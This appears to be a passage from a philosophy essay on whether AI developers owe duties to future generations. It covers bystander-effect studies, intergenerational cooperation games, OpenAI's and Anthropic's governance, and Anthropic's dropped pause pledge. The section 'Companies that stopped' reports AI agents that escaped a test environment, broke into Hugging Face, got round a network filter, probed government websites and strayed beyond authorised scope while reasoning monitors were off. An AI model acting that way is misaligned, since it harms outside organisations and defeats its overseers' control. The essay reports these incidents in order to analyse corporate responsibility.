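By the time the tester's warning reaches the board, nine directors and several managers have read it. Each may feel less need to act because the others know too. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. It describes how people feel and behave, so it can't establish dilution, the claim that each director owes less. Similarly, people often feel less guilty about a wrong as the years pass, but that doesn't show that the wrong has become less serious.

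### A seizure over the intercom

The research began after a man stabbed Kitty Genovese to death in New York in 1964. The *New York Times* reported that 38 witnesses had done nothing, though later researchers have questioned that account. In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) suspected that the number of witnesses explained their inaction better than indifference did.

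They put each student alone in a small room, supposedly to discuss college life with other students over an intercom. One speaker mentioned that he was prone to seizures. Later he began to stammer and choke, said he was going to die and begged for help. All the voices were recordings, but some students believed that only they could hear him, while others believed that one or four other students could too.

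| Others who could hear | Students | Reported the seizure before the voice cut out | Average time to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds |
| One | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds |
| Four | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds |

Every student who felt solely responsible went for help within six minutes, but only 62% of those who thought four others were listening ever did. The rest were concerned too, and many had trembling hands and asked the experimenter whether the man was all right. They knew other people could hear him, but said this hadn't affected what they did.

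Having more listeners would have reduced the man's chance of getting help by less than the table suggests. If five listeners each have a 31% chance of reporting and act independently, there is an 84% chance that at least one will, almost the same as with a single listener. But help would come later, because after 45 seconds a lone listener had about an even chance of having reported the seizure, while a group of five had almost none.

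A student who knew these figures could correctly think that her own report mattered less when four others were listening, since there was only a 23% chance that all four would stay in their rooms. But walking down a corridor took her almost no effort and the man might have been dying, so a 23% chance was more than enough reason to go, and the students who stayed in their rooms did less than they were obliged to do.

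Many later experiments found the same effect. Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011) combined 105 results from more than 7,700 participants in *The Bystander-Effect* and found that the presence of others reduced helping by an average of about a third of a standard deviation (−0.35). If you picked one person who was alone and one who was with others at random, the person who was alone would be more helpful about 60% of the time.

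The effect was weaker in emergencies that looked dangerous, perhaps because people recognise them sooner. The Psychologist describes an earlier experiment by Fischer in which a man became violent towards a woman. When the man was small and skinny, 50% of participants who were alone went to help her, compared with 6% of those with someone beside them. When he was large, the figures were 44% and 40%.

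Evidence from real street fights is also encouraging. *Would I be Helped?* (Philpot, Liebst and colleagues, 2020) examined 219 conflicts filmed by surveillance cameras in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. In 90.9% of them, at least one bystander tried to calm things down, for example by pulling an aggressor away, and this was more likely when more bystanders were present. These findings are compatible with the seizure experiment, because on average 16 bystanders were present and fewer than four visibly intervened. The study could not test whether each bystander would have been more likely to help if alone.

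### From strangers to colleagues

In a street fight, the danger is obvious, the victim is in sight and it all usually ends within minutes. For a flaw that may hurt people in 2100, the AI developer's engineers have only an estimate in a report. If Fischer and colleagues are right about why danger makes bystanders more likely to help, people in the engineers' position are especially likely to leave the problem to others.

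The bystander effect may be weaker among colleagues than among strangers. Colleagues usually know each other, and Fischer et al. found a weaker effect when bystanders did. Colleagues also have assigned jobs, and Lumen Learning's *Group Behavior*, a psychology textbook, states that roles and training can override the effect, so that teachers and first responders are more likely to act. That is plausible for the person whose role it is, but knowing that the company employs a head of safety could give everyone else one more reason to do nothing. Darley and Latané told five students that the other listener had worked in hospital emergency wards, and all five still reported the seizure. But that is a small sample, and fetching the experimenter took no medical skill.

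Unlike the students, employees can also talk to each other, but this doesn't always help. Stalder (2008), in *Revisiting the issue of safety in numbers*, reanalysed earlier experiments and found that larger groups were more likely to produce a helper when communication between bystanders was restricted. When bystanders could communicate fully, group size made no difference to whether anyone helped.

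Another of Latané and Darley's experiments suggests a reason. They let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported it, but someone reported it in only 38% of the groups of three. Each student could see the others sitting calmly and took this as a sign that nothing was wrong. Four worried reviewers at a release meeting may likewise reassure each other by looking calm. The company would probably learn more by having each of them write down an opinion before they meet.

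A friendlier workplace may not stop people in groups from neglecting others either. PsyPost's *Gratitude makes people more helpful but it doesn't overcome the bystander effect* describes a game in which participants privately decided whether to give up points to help someone. They helped less often as the number of possible helpers rose from one to three to five. Participants whom the researchers had made grateful gave more, but they too gave less when there were more possible helpers.

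Interviews with people who build AI suggest that dividing up the work can make it easier to pass responsibility along. David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers in companies, universities and open-source projects for *Dislocated Accountabilities in the "AI Supply Chain"* (2023). Under guidelines on responsible AI, these engineers were supposed to consider how their systems might do harm, but many did not think this was their job, or that they had the power or knowledge to do it. They assembled software from parts others had written and handed the result to somebody else, so they tended to see the problem as belonging to whoever came before or after them.

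Will Orr and Jenny Davis had found something similar when they interviewed 21 practitioners in Australia for *Attributions of Ethical Responsibility by Artificial Intelligence Practitioners* (2020). The practitioners accepted limited responsibility themselves and assigned the rest to the organisations that set the terms of their work, to users, and to AI systems that changed after development.

Both studies are small, and neither can show how staff at today's largest AI developers think. Interviews are also limited because, as the seizure experiment showed, people may not know what influences them. And some of these engineers may have been right. Someone who writes a general-purpose component often can't tell which hospital will use it or stop the hospital from misusing it. Her answer then describes how little power she has, which an ethics course won't change.

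Giving each known risk a named owner might help. The students who thought nobody else could hear the seizure all went for help, and a company can partly recreate their situation. Suppose the AI developer makes one manager, Ruth, answerable for the possible flaw in water systems, gives her the authority to delay a release, and names a successor whenever she moves on. Ruth can no longer assume someone else is dealing with the flaw. This extrapolates a good deal from a laboratory emergency that lasted six minutes. The arrangement could also backfire if her colleagues stopped looking for the flaw because they considered it Ruth's problem, so they would still need a clear duty to tell her whatever they found.

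### A pool left for the next group

Unlike bystanders, who act separately, a board decides together, and deciding together can make people more selfish. In 2003 Tim Wildschut and colleagues combined the results of experiments using games such as the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does. Groups playing against groups were markedly more competitive than individuals playing against individuals, partly out of greed and partly out of fear that the other group would be greedy. People born in 2100 can't take advantage of anyone in 2026, so a board has no reason to fear them, but it might still be greedy at their expense.

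Hauser, Rand and colleagues, in *Cooperating with the future* (2014), devised a game to test this. Five people share a pool of 100 units, and each can take up to 20. If they take no more than 50 in total, the pool refills for the next five people. If they take more, it stays empty for every later group. Each group has an 80% chance of being followed by another. Later groups cannot reward or punish earlier ones.

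When people chose freely, 68% of them took a fair share of 10 units or fewer, but the pools still ran out. Of 18 games that reached a second group, only four had a full pool left. Two pools refilled for the third group and none for the fourth. A group of mostly considerate people can easily leave later groups without a pool. If four people take 10 units each and the fifth takes 20, the total is 60 and the pool is gone.

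In another version, each person proposed an amount and all five received the median, or middle, proposal. All 20 pools survived in every generation. This was partly because the median is modest as long as at least three of the five proposals are. If 68% of people are willing to take a fair share, about 81% of randomly chosen groups of five will include at least three such people. But the proportion willing to take a fair share also rose to 88% when people voted, and at that level about 99% of groups would include at least three.

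Hauser and colleagues think the vote reassured people who were willing to make a sacrifice as long as others in their group did too. In a post on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics, they left open whether the vote had also made people feel more responsible for the future, or had only given those who already felt responsible the confidence to act.

Whether a group neglects future people seems to depend heavily on how it makes decisions. The five people who chose freely, and so resembled an unorganised group, left nothing for their successors, while similar people who used a shared voting procedure left a full pool. The experiment had no version in which one person controlled the whole pool, so it doesn't show whether a voting group treats future people better than an individual would.

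The vote also has to bind everyone. When Hauser and colleagues let two of the five people ignore it, far fewer pools survived. In simulations based on the participants' choices, 1.5% of these pools lasted 15 generations, compared with 84% when the vote bound all five. An AI developer whose chief executive can release a model after its release committee votes to wait is closer to the groups in which two people could ignore the vote.

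Another difficulty is that nobody can tell the directors exactly how much caution is enough. In *Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation, Even When the Tipping Point Threshold is Ambiguous*, Balmford, Marino and Hauser (2023) ran a similar game online with 415 people. The pool refilled if a group took no more than 40 units, but some groups knew only that the limit was between 30 and 50. The table shows how often groups left enough for the pool to refill.

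| | Knew the limit | Knew only the range |
|---|---|---|
| Free choice | 17% | 23% |
| Median vote | 88% | 85% |

Balmford and colleagues also tested how much of this improvement came from the counting rule, by running simulations that treated the amounts people had chosen freely as votes. For people who knew the limit, this raised the success rate only from 19% to 33%, while real voting produced 90%, so most of the improvement came from people choosing differently. For people who knew only the range, the counting rule alone raised the rate from 8% to 56%, and real voting raised it to 78%. If this result carries over to companies, a binding vote would help directors even if it didn't make any of them more considerate.

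However, a vote can only strengthen what the majority already wants. If just 40% of people were willing to take a fair share, one person chosen at random to decide for everyone would save the pool 40% of the time, but a majority of five would save it only about 32% of the time. Directors whose wealth depends on the company's share price may also not resemble the people in these experiments, who could win at most a dollar in the online version. Balmford and colleagues cite evidence that the size of the stakes matters little in such games, but no experiment can pay participants what an early release might be worth to a director. They also cite a study in which cooperation fell when groups elected representatives to decide for them. Shareholders elect directors, so a company's board may resemble those representatives more than it resembles five people voting for themselves.

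### Giving future people a voice

People can neglect the future even when they act alone. Shahen, Kotani and Saijo (2021), in *Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations*, studied a queue of individuals, each representing one generation. In simplified numbers, each person could take $12 and impose an irreversible cost of $3 on those behind her, or take $9 and impose none. People were more likely to take the larger sum if many of those ahead of them had done so, or if refusing it meant giving up a large part of their earnings. An AI developer that has rushed out its last three models may therefore find it harder to delay the fourth.

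How a choice is described may matter too. In *Leaving a Legacy* (2010), the management scholar Kimberly Wade-Benzoni, with Harris Sondak and Adam Galinsky, found that people were more generous to later generations when dividing a burden than when dividing a benefit. They also felt more responsible and thought more about how others would remember them. The directors could describe a delay as giving up revenue so that future patients can have better hospitals, or an early release as leaving those patients with a defect. The facts are the same, but on this evidence the second description would make the directors more careful.

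Future people also can't take part in the deals that affect them. *Study suggests present generation's negotiators ignore consequences for future generations* (2023) reports research from the German universities of Leuphana and Hildesheim in which negotiators pursued their own generation's interests at the expense of later ones. Without any ill will, a hospital chain that wants a low price and an AI developer that wants to skip a year of testing could agree to both and leave the risk to patients who aren't born yet.

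One remedy is to have someone in the group speak for future people. In *Negotiating with the Future* (Kamijo and colleagues, 2017), groups of three chose between an option that paid them more and one that left more for later groups. In some groups, one member represented future generations. Groups with such a member chose the sustainable option 60% of the time, compared with 28% for groups without one. Shahen and colleagues found a similar effect without a representative. They asked each person to imagine being in the next generation and say what she would want the present one to do, before making her own choice. People who had done this were less likely to take the larger sum, even when many of those before them had taken it.

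Bogacki and Letmathe (2021), in *Representatives of future generations as promoters of sustainability in corporate decision processes*, apply the idea to companies, where they think decision-makers often consider only the short term and neglect investments that would benefit later generations. A company representative would face pressures that a student playing the part for an hour in a laboratory doesn't. A representative on the AI developer's board, for example, might want another term, own shares, or get tired of always objecting.

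Some of these problems have familiar solutions. The company could appoint her for a single long term, pay her a fixed salary with no shares, and let someone other than the chief executive choose her successor. It would also have to decide whether she can only speak or can also delay a release. Kamijo and colleagues' result suggests that one representative can change what a group of three decides, but on a board of nine the other eight could still outvote her. Asking directors to imagine themselves in a future generation costs much less and needs no new seat. Before voting, each director could write down what they would want the company to do if they were going to be a patient in 2100, and the company could record the answer beside their vote in the minutes.

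## Have AI developers taken on obligations to future people?

When a director imagines being a patient in 2100 and records what she would want, she is only guiding her own vote. But some AI developers have told the public that they work for humanity. If such statements create obligations, these companies may owe people born in 2100 something that a chemical company doesn't, because they chose to make that commitment.

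### OpenAI's duty to humanity

OpenAI wrote in its 2018 Charter that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity," meaning that it would put humanity's interests before its own. It also committed to stop competing with any careful rival that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, and to help that rival instead. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

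OpenAI doesn't say in the Charter whether "humanity" includes people not yet born. On a narrow reading, it means everyone alive when AGI arrives, which already includes children born since 2018. A wider reading that includes later generations seems more natural, because hardly anyone would say that a company had served humanity if it made the living rich and left their great-grandchildren without safe water. But "humanity" might also mean the species, as something worth preserving. The duty would then be undirected, so the people of 2100 would have no claim of their own under it.

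OpenAI began as a nonprofit. In October 2025 it turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group. Such a company has a legal duty to pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held 26% of the Group's shares after the change, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The Foundation appoints all the Group's directors and can replace them at any time.

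The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed OpenAI's restructuring in return for 20 concessions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed the restructuring, thinks the most important one is that directors may consider only the mission when making safety and security decisions. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* adds that the Foundation's safety committee can halt a release even if the company's risk thresholds would permit it.

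These terms are far easier to enforce than one sentence in a charter. People born in 2100 can't sue OpenAI for neglecting humanity, and neither can most people alive today, but attorneys general can act on behalf of the public that a charity serves. Charities have always been able to serve people not yet born, as university endowments do.

Enforcement inside OpenAI depends on the Foundation's directors, almost all of whom also sit on the Group's board. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the safety committee, whose members are all part-time, had any staff of its own. The Foundation has since appointed Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, to its board and to the committee. He and the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, can attend the Group's board meetings but can't vote there.

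Ebrahim, a professor of management, noticed that OpenAI had also dropped the word "safely" from its mission in a tax form covering 2024. Gioino (2026) reported concern that OpenAI would now care less about safety. But the mission statement in OpenAI's 2018 Charter didn't include the word either, so its removal is weaker evidence than it looks. It seems more significant that OpenAI no longer describes its work as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return".

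In April 2026 OpenAI published a new set of principles. Index.vn describes a shift from commitments by OpenAI to suggestions for the whole industry. *Their principles*, a hostile essay, contrasts the "verbs of a fiduciary" in OpenAI's earlier Charter with the "verbs of a press release" in the new principles. The Charter still has some legal weight, because the attorneys general required OpenAI Group to adopt it. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that it would still stop competing and help a rival.

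### Anthropic's long-term purpose

When Anthropic's founders set up the company in 2021, they stated its purpose as developing AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Willison (2026) compared versions of the document and found that later ones instead use the phrase "the long term benefit of humanity". That phrase is hard to read as excluding future people, because if the long term lasts even a century, nearly everyone alive at the end of it has yet to be born.

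Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public, Anthropic says it must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its public purpose. A duty to balance these is weaker than OpenAI's "primary" duty. In an earlier account of its structure, Anthropic said the result was "legal latitude" for its board, which allows directors to protect future people but doesn't oblige them to.

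Delaware law lets stockholders sue if directors fail to balance these interests, and in a listed company, a group holding $2 million of shares can do so. But under the same law, directors owe no duty to a person merely because she has an interest in the public benefit. Investors can therefore sue over Anthropic's purpose, but a person born in 2100 could not unless she owned shares.

Anthropic's main safeguard is its Long-Term Benefit Trust. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) presents the trust as an addition to the ordinary public-benefit form. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and can generally elect and remove a majority of its directors. *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* (NDTV Profit) points out that they can't dismiss the chief executive themselves, so they would have to act through the directors they choose.

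The Trust's board majority is also less secure than it sounds. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* explains that the trustees elect three of the seven directors and other shareholders elect three. The trustees nominate the seventh, who may have the deciding vote, but they need the consent of a committee that the founders will probably control. The seven founders also have 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads these arrangements as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust.

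Anthropic's founders won't be running the company in 2100. Libnanews' *Anthropic* reports that their special vote starts to expire once there have been fewer than three eligible founders for 90 days. The Trust can continue after that. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* adds that even if the Trust's share passed to someone with no commitment to the mission, directors would still have to follow the provisions on public benefit. On paper, Anthropic's structure gives the Trust more influence over time, which suits a duty to people far in the future, but no trustee has the specific job of representing them.

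Other developers have bound themselves less. Google DeepMind says its mission is to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity, but its parent company, Alphabet, is an ordinary corporation, as is Meta. xAI started as a public benefit corporation in Nevada in 2023 and gave up that status the next year. Google's 2004 prospectus included the motto "Don't Be Evil", which had no legal force, according to ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026).

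### Promise, vow or plan

In *The Punctilio of Humanity*, Latsonas (2026) introduces the puzzle of OpenAI's duties with the example of Ben, a vegan who lectures everyone about the harm that eating meat does to humanity. One evening Ben orders a steak and says he has reconsidered. His friends may find this annoying, but he hasn't wronged them. It would be different if he had promised a flatmate to keep meat out of the kitchen and she had moved in because of that promise.

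People born in 2100 can't accept a promise or release anyone from it, so OpenAI could not have promised them anything in 2018. But like the chemical company with its wells, it could have made a promise to living people for the benefit of later ones. OpenAI's pledge to help a careful rival fits this reading well, because the rival could accept or decline the help, even though the pledge is meant to protect everyone else.

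The concessions of 2025 fit even better, because two attorneys general accepted them and can insist on them. But the attorneys general, like the town council, could also agree to drop the concessions, so these terms protect later people only while someone living cares enough to hold the company to them.

A vow doesn't need anyone to accept it. Someone who vows never to drink again may tell nobody. But she seems free to release herself whenever she likes, and Thomas Hobbes concluded in *Leviathan* (1651) that "he that is bound to himself only, is not bound". Still, people who take vows seriously accept only some reasons for setting them aside. If her doctor prescribes a medicine that contains alcohol, she can take it. She can't drink at a party just because everyone else is drinking, since she made the vow to resist that kind of pressure. On this reading, a company that vowed to protect humanity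 could revise its vow for humanity's sake but not because keeping it had become expensive. If it broke the vow, future people could still complain about any resulting harm, but not that the company had broken a promise to them.

On the weakest reading, these are statements of intent, like Ben's veganism. A company that announces a plan has to mean it at the time and ought to warn people who rely on the plan before changing it, but it isn't obliged to anyone to carry it out.

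### The pledge to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for managing catastrophic risks, in September 2023. It said then, as quoted by PC Gamer, that the rules "implicitly" required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, has no such general requirement.

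Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change:

- Tests had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either.
- Governments had acted slowly, and American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth.
- The strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company. Anthropic cited a RAND report which found that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible".

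These reasons rest on an argument about competition. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) states that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research.

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised regular reports on the risks of its models. It also kept a narrower commitment to delay development. For example, if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. That commitment lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

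Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, were at first mainly critical. They thought dropping the pledge made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking a public pledge would have brought scrutiny and perhaps regulation. They also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse. They came to prefer the new policy on balance, because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause and would rather it admitted this than kept a commitment it wouldn't follow. The old rules also gave the company a reason not to declare a model dangerous, since doing so could trigger a very costly pause.

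Whether Anthropic broke a promise depends on what it promised. The first version of its policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. The second version, from October 2024, added a broader exception in a footnote, for cases where a competitor was about to reach the same danger level without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic had also always said that it would revise the policy. A defender can therefore say that anyone who accepted the promise also accepted the exception.

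That defence is too quick. The eighteenth-century philosopher William Paley held that a promise binds the promisor to what he believed the other side took it to mean. His example was a commander who promised a garrison that no blood would be shed if they surrendered, and then buried them alive. Williams and Freund write that Anthropic gave the impression that its pledge was binding and failed to correct people who took it that way. If staff joined the company, or officials held back from regulating it, partly because they believed it would pause on its own, they had a complaint in February 2026. The company announced the new policy on the day it took effect, leaving outsiders no time to object.

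On the vow reading, it matters why Anthropic changed its mind. Commercial pressure was an obvious temptation for the pledge to guard against, and the company dropped the pledge mainly because its competitors would not stop. That looks like giving up a vow of sobriety because everyone else at the party is drinking. But Anthropic argues that pausing alone could make the world less safe, which would make its reason more like the doctor's prescription. Outsiders can't easily tell which it was, because concern for either safety or revenue would have led to the same revision.

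The new policy is easier to defend as a statement of intent. Anthropic calls the goals in its safety roadmap public targets rather than hard commitments, so it can't be accused of hiding their status. Its board can change the policy after consulting the Trust, even without the Trust's consent. By July 2026 the policy had reached version 3.4, after four revisions in less than five months.

The old pledge is best read as a promise, though Anthropic promised less than many people thought. Future people were never a party to it, and they lost little when Anthropic dropped it, because a developer already has a duty not to expose them to reckless risks and can't cancel that duty by editing a document. The old policy may even make the company's position worse if something goes wrong, because Anthropic wrote down which safeguards it considered necessary and could hardly say later that nobody had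 thought of them.

### Companies that stopped

A company can have obligations of its own only if it can weigh moral reasons and let them control what it does. In the summer of 2026, both developers gave some evidence about whether they can do this.

In July, agents built on OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused part of its training. On 18 August it announced that it would adopt new safeguards, and on 28 August it restarted its largest training run. Anthropic, whose models had also got into other organisations' systems, said at the end of August that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September OpenAI paused again. The Press Trust of India reported that this happened after an agent got round a network filter, but the Associated Press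 linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed government websites. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

These decisions show that the companies can stop. A developer that has done so can't plausibly say that its contracts, investors and rivals prevent it from stopping for even a few weeks. On List's account, having a real alternative is part of what makes a decision free. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is particularly useful evidence because OpenAI acted before the public had the model.

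But a chief executive could order a pause by himself, and a collectivist needs evidence about the organisation. Kolter's testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI is more helpful. He said that the safety committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, that its requests for more information had caused other delays, and that nobody had pushed back. This suggests a working procedure that can delay a release. Not For Private Gain notes that nobody outside knows when or why the committee used this power.

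The same summer shows how poorly the information can be passed on. OpenAI's responders connected suspicious activity with the evaluation on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". Agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and the company resumed its cyber evaluations three days later. OpenAI has admitted that its software for monitoring its models' reasoning wasn't running on those evaluations. It learned that its own models were behind the attack only after Hugging Face had made the attack public. In this respect OpenAI resembles Collins and de Haan's mining company, whose departments could each have helped to prevent the dam's collapse. Such an organisation is able to bear duties but is failing to use that ability, which is a reason to blame the organisation rather than excuse it.

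None of this shows why the companies stopped. Hugging Face had reported the attack to the police. OpenAI was facing lawsuits over safety and was reportedly planning to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner, so it had legal and financial reasons to avoid a second break-in. The people at risk were also alive and able to complain. Neither company has publicly reported delaying a profitable model over a harm that would affect only people not yet born.

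Anthropic's stock market listing has since added a new source of pressure. Mowshowitz takes its filing to mean that the company will not slow down on its own, though it will accept outside evaluators, and that it expects to lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to improve its own AI. He thinks the company plays down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. But Anthropic also warned that its public purpose might lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, even at a cost to investors. This weakens Friedman's objection in Anthropic's case, since people who bought the shares in November can hardly say that a safety delay spends their money without their consent.

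### The sceptical reading

A sceptic will say that AI developers' talk of benefiting humanity is advertising that helps them recruit idealistic staff and reassure governments. On this view, they risk almost nothing by it, because nobody from 2100 will check whether they kept their word. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that the real test will come when the public benefit "becomes costly".

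The sceptic's more serious charge is that this language gives the companies a reason to build the technology they say is dangerous. OpenAI wrote in its Charter that it "must be on the cutting edge" of AI to influence AI's effect on society. Anthropic argues that if it paused alone, less careful developers would set the pace. In both cases, concern for humanity becomes a reason to keep developing AI. The argument becomes almost impossible to resist if the company adds up every future life, as Sagan did. Kreps thinks some people in Silicon Valley sincerely believe that their work is for the good of humanity, but sincerity doesn't answer this charge, because a company that believed this would be even harder to stop.

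One reply is that a commitment can bind whatever the motive for making it. A man who promises to repay a loan only to impress his date still owes the money. Some of these commitments also required concessions. Anthropic's founders gave trustees with no shares a large say over who sits on the board, and OpenAI accepted that its directors must not weigh investors' financial interests against safety. A company that wants a good reputation also has a reason to keep its word, at least while others can see whether it does.

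This reply works for commitments that a company could be caught breaking. If OpenAI's directors released a model against the safety committee's instructions, a state official could find out and act. It is much harder to imagine evidence in 2030 that Anthropic had failed to pursue the long-term benefit of humanity, because the company could describe almost any successful product as a step towards that goal. OpenAI must publish a yearly report on its mission, and the first is due around the end of 2026. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to say when the safety committee stopped or delayed a model, which would give the sceptic something to check. OpenAI could also use the report to say whether it counts people not yet born as part of humanity.

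## What does the duty require of an AI developer whose rivals will carry on?

If OpenAI does count people not yet born as part of humanity, it still has to decide how much risk it may expose them to. So does every other AI developer, and each can point out that its rivals will release their own models whatever it does.

### One release, three standards

Suppose the nine directors now have firmer figures. If they release the model today, there is a 1% chance that water and power systems will fail irreversibly, killing 100 million people over the next century, most of them not yet born. Another year of testing would halve that chance, but 200,000 people who are ill now would die during that year without treatments the model could have provided. Releasing today would therefore cause a million deaths on average, and waiting would prevent half of them but leave the 200,000 patients to die.

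The board could apply the standard that nobody may impose a grave risk on others without adequate justification. A justification is adequate only if there is no safer way to get most of the benefit and the company can defend the risk to the people who bear it. Releasing today fails the first condition, because a year of testing would remove half the risk and keep the benefits for everyone except the patients who can't wait. Even if more testing would achieve nothing, the directors would still have to explain to someone born in 2100 why they accepted a 1% risk to her water supply.

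Under a standard of due care, the company must test the model as thoroughly as a competent developer would, tell hospitals and regulators what it found, and keep the ability to withdraw or repair the model. An outsider can check this fairly easily by reading the test records. Due care suits products that fail in small ways, because the manufacturer can recall them and learn from the mistake, but it is less suitable for failures that nobody can reverse. An airline that has made every possible check and still finds a 1% chance that a plane will crash must keep it on the ground. Around 100,000 airliners take off every day, so if they all flew at that risk, about a thousand would crash. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) quotes a former US homeland security official, Nick Reese, who complains that people don't tolerate airline crashes but do tolerate significant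 failures of AI.

The directors could instead do whatever has the best expected result, counting all future people equally with those alive now. On the figures above, they should wait, because half a million is more than 200,000.

| | Adequate justification | Due care | Best expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year of testing would halve the 1% risk | Wait | Wait | Wait, unless the delay costs more than 500,000 lives |
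| No further testing would help | Don't release, unless the company can defend the risk to those who bear it | Release only if the company could still stop the failure | Release if the model would save more than a million lives |
| No further testing would help, but the model would cut the risk of an equally deadly pandemic from 3% to 1% | Probably release, since the same people are safer overall | Release only if the company could still stop the failure | Release |

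The standard of the best expected result is hard to apply because it depends heavily on figures nobody knows. It would require the directors to release at once if the delay meant losing 600,000 patients instead of 200,000, and they could easily be wrong about the number by a factor of three. The other two standards work best together, because a developer can't know what risk it has to justify until it runs the tests, and even after running them all it may have found a risk it can't justify.

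### Patients who can't wait

The 200,000 patients have the strongest case against delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. About 7 million people die worldwide in any six weeks. If AI will one day give one in ten such people many more years of life, setting that day back by six weeks would mean about 700,000 people miss out. A delay at one company would set progress back by much less than six weeks, but some people alive today would still die because of it.

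These patients have a claim to be helped, whereas the people of 2100 have a claim not to be endangered. That difference doesn't always settle whether imposing a risk is permissible. An ambulance may drive fast through a town even though this puts pedestrians at some risk, partly because any of them might need an ambulance one day.

But someone born in 2100 gains very little from the hurry, which causes the extra half-point of risk. She may owe her health to AI, but a cure discovered in 2028 will serve her as well as one discovered in 2027. Progress accumulates, but a year's head start now would leave her a year further ahead only if the whole of science were held up until this one model was released, which is unlikely. The patients' claim is a good reason to test quickly and to let hospitals use the model under close supervision while testing continues, but a much weaker reason to build it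 into water systems that nobody can later replace.

Longtermists, who think that our effects on the very distant future matter most, reach a more extreme conclusion. Nick Bostrom argued in "Astronomical Waste" (2003) that, for a utilitarian, cutting the risk of human extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. If humanity could last a billion years, 1% of that future is ten million years. By this reasoning, a one-year delay counts for almost nothing, even including the deaths of patients during that year.

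Like Sagan's count of future lives, this sum can give a company a reason to hurry if it believes its lead makes extinction slightly less likely. In *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI*, Crary (2026) argues that longtermism has given AI companies such a reason. She says it lets them present building very powerful AI as philanthropy and play down the harm they are already doing, for example to privacy and the climate. She compares its logic to that of Thanos, a film villain who kills on a vast scale to bring about a better world.

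Crary argues partly from history, tracing longtermism to Silicon Valley enthusiasts for transcending the human body and pointing out that AI billionaires fund institutes that promote it. This is a reason to read longtermist arguments carefully, but it doesn't show that any step in them is false. Her complaint that totals of future wellbeing conceal injustice to particular people is stronger, as the patients' case shows. Not all longtermists ignore this problem. William MacAskill warns in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) against doing harm because a calculation predicts good consequences. Delay comes out better in Bostrom's calculation unless a company can show that its haste makes extinction less likely.

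We can take the people of 2100 seriously without these totals. Under the standard of adequate justification, the company may not recklessly endanger a woman born that year, however many people come after her.

### "If we don't, they will"

Suppose releasing the model adds a 1% risk of catastrophe. If the company doesn't release it, a rival will sell a similar model to the same hospitals and water companies, adding a 0.9% risk. Abstaining then lowers the risk by only 0.1 percentage points. In the running example, that prevents 100,000 deaths on average, instead of the million it would prevent if no rival stepped in.

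A consequentialist, who judges an act by its results, should use the smaller figure. If the rival is careless and would add 1.2%, abstaining makes things worse by 0.2 points, and the company ought to release. AI developers often reason like this. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, complains that Amodei's January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, flatly asserts that others will go ahead regardless.

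The argument is weaker than it seems, even for a consequentialist, because a company can't weigh the whole benefit of its model against only the small difference the model makes to the risk. If a rival would replace most of the risk, it would replace most of the benefit too. Suppose the rival's model would save 190,000 of the 200,000 patients. Abstaining would then prevent 100,000 deaths on average but leave 10,000 patients unsaved, so the company should abstain unless doing so has other major drawbacks.

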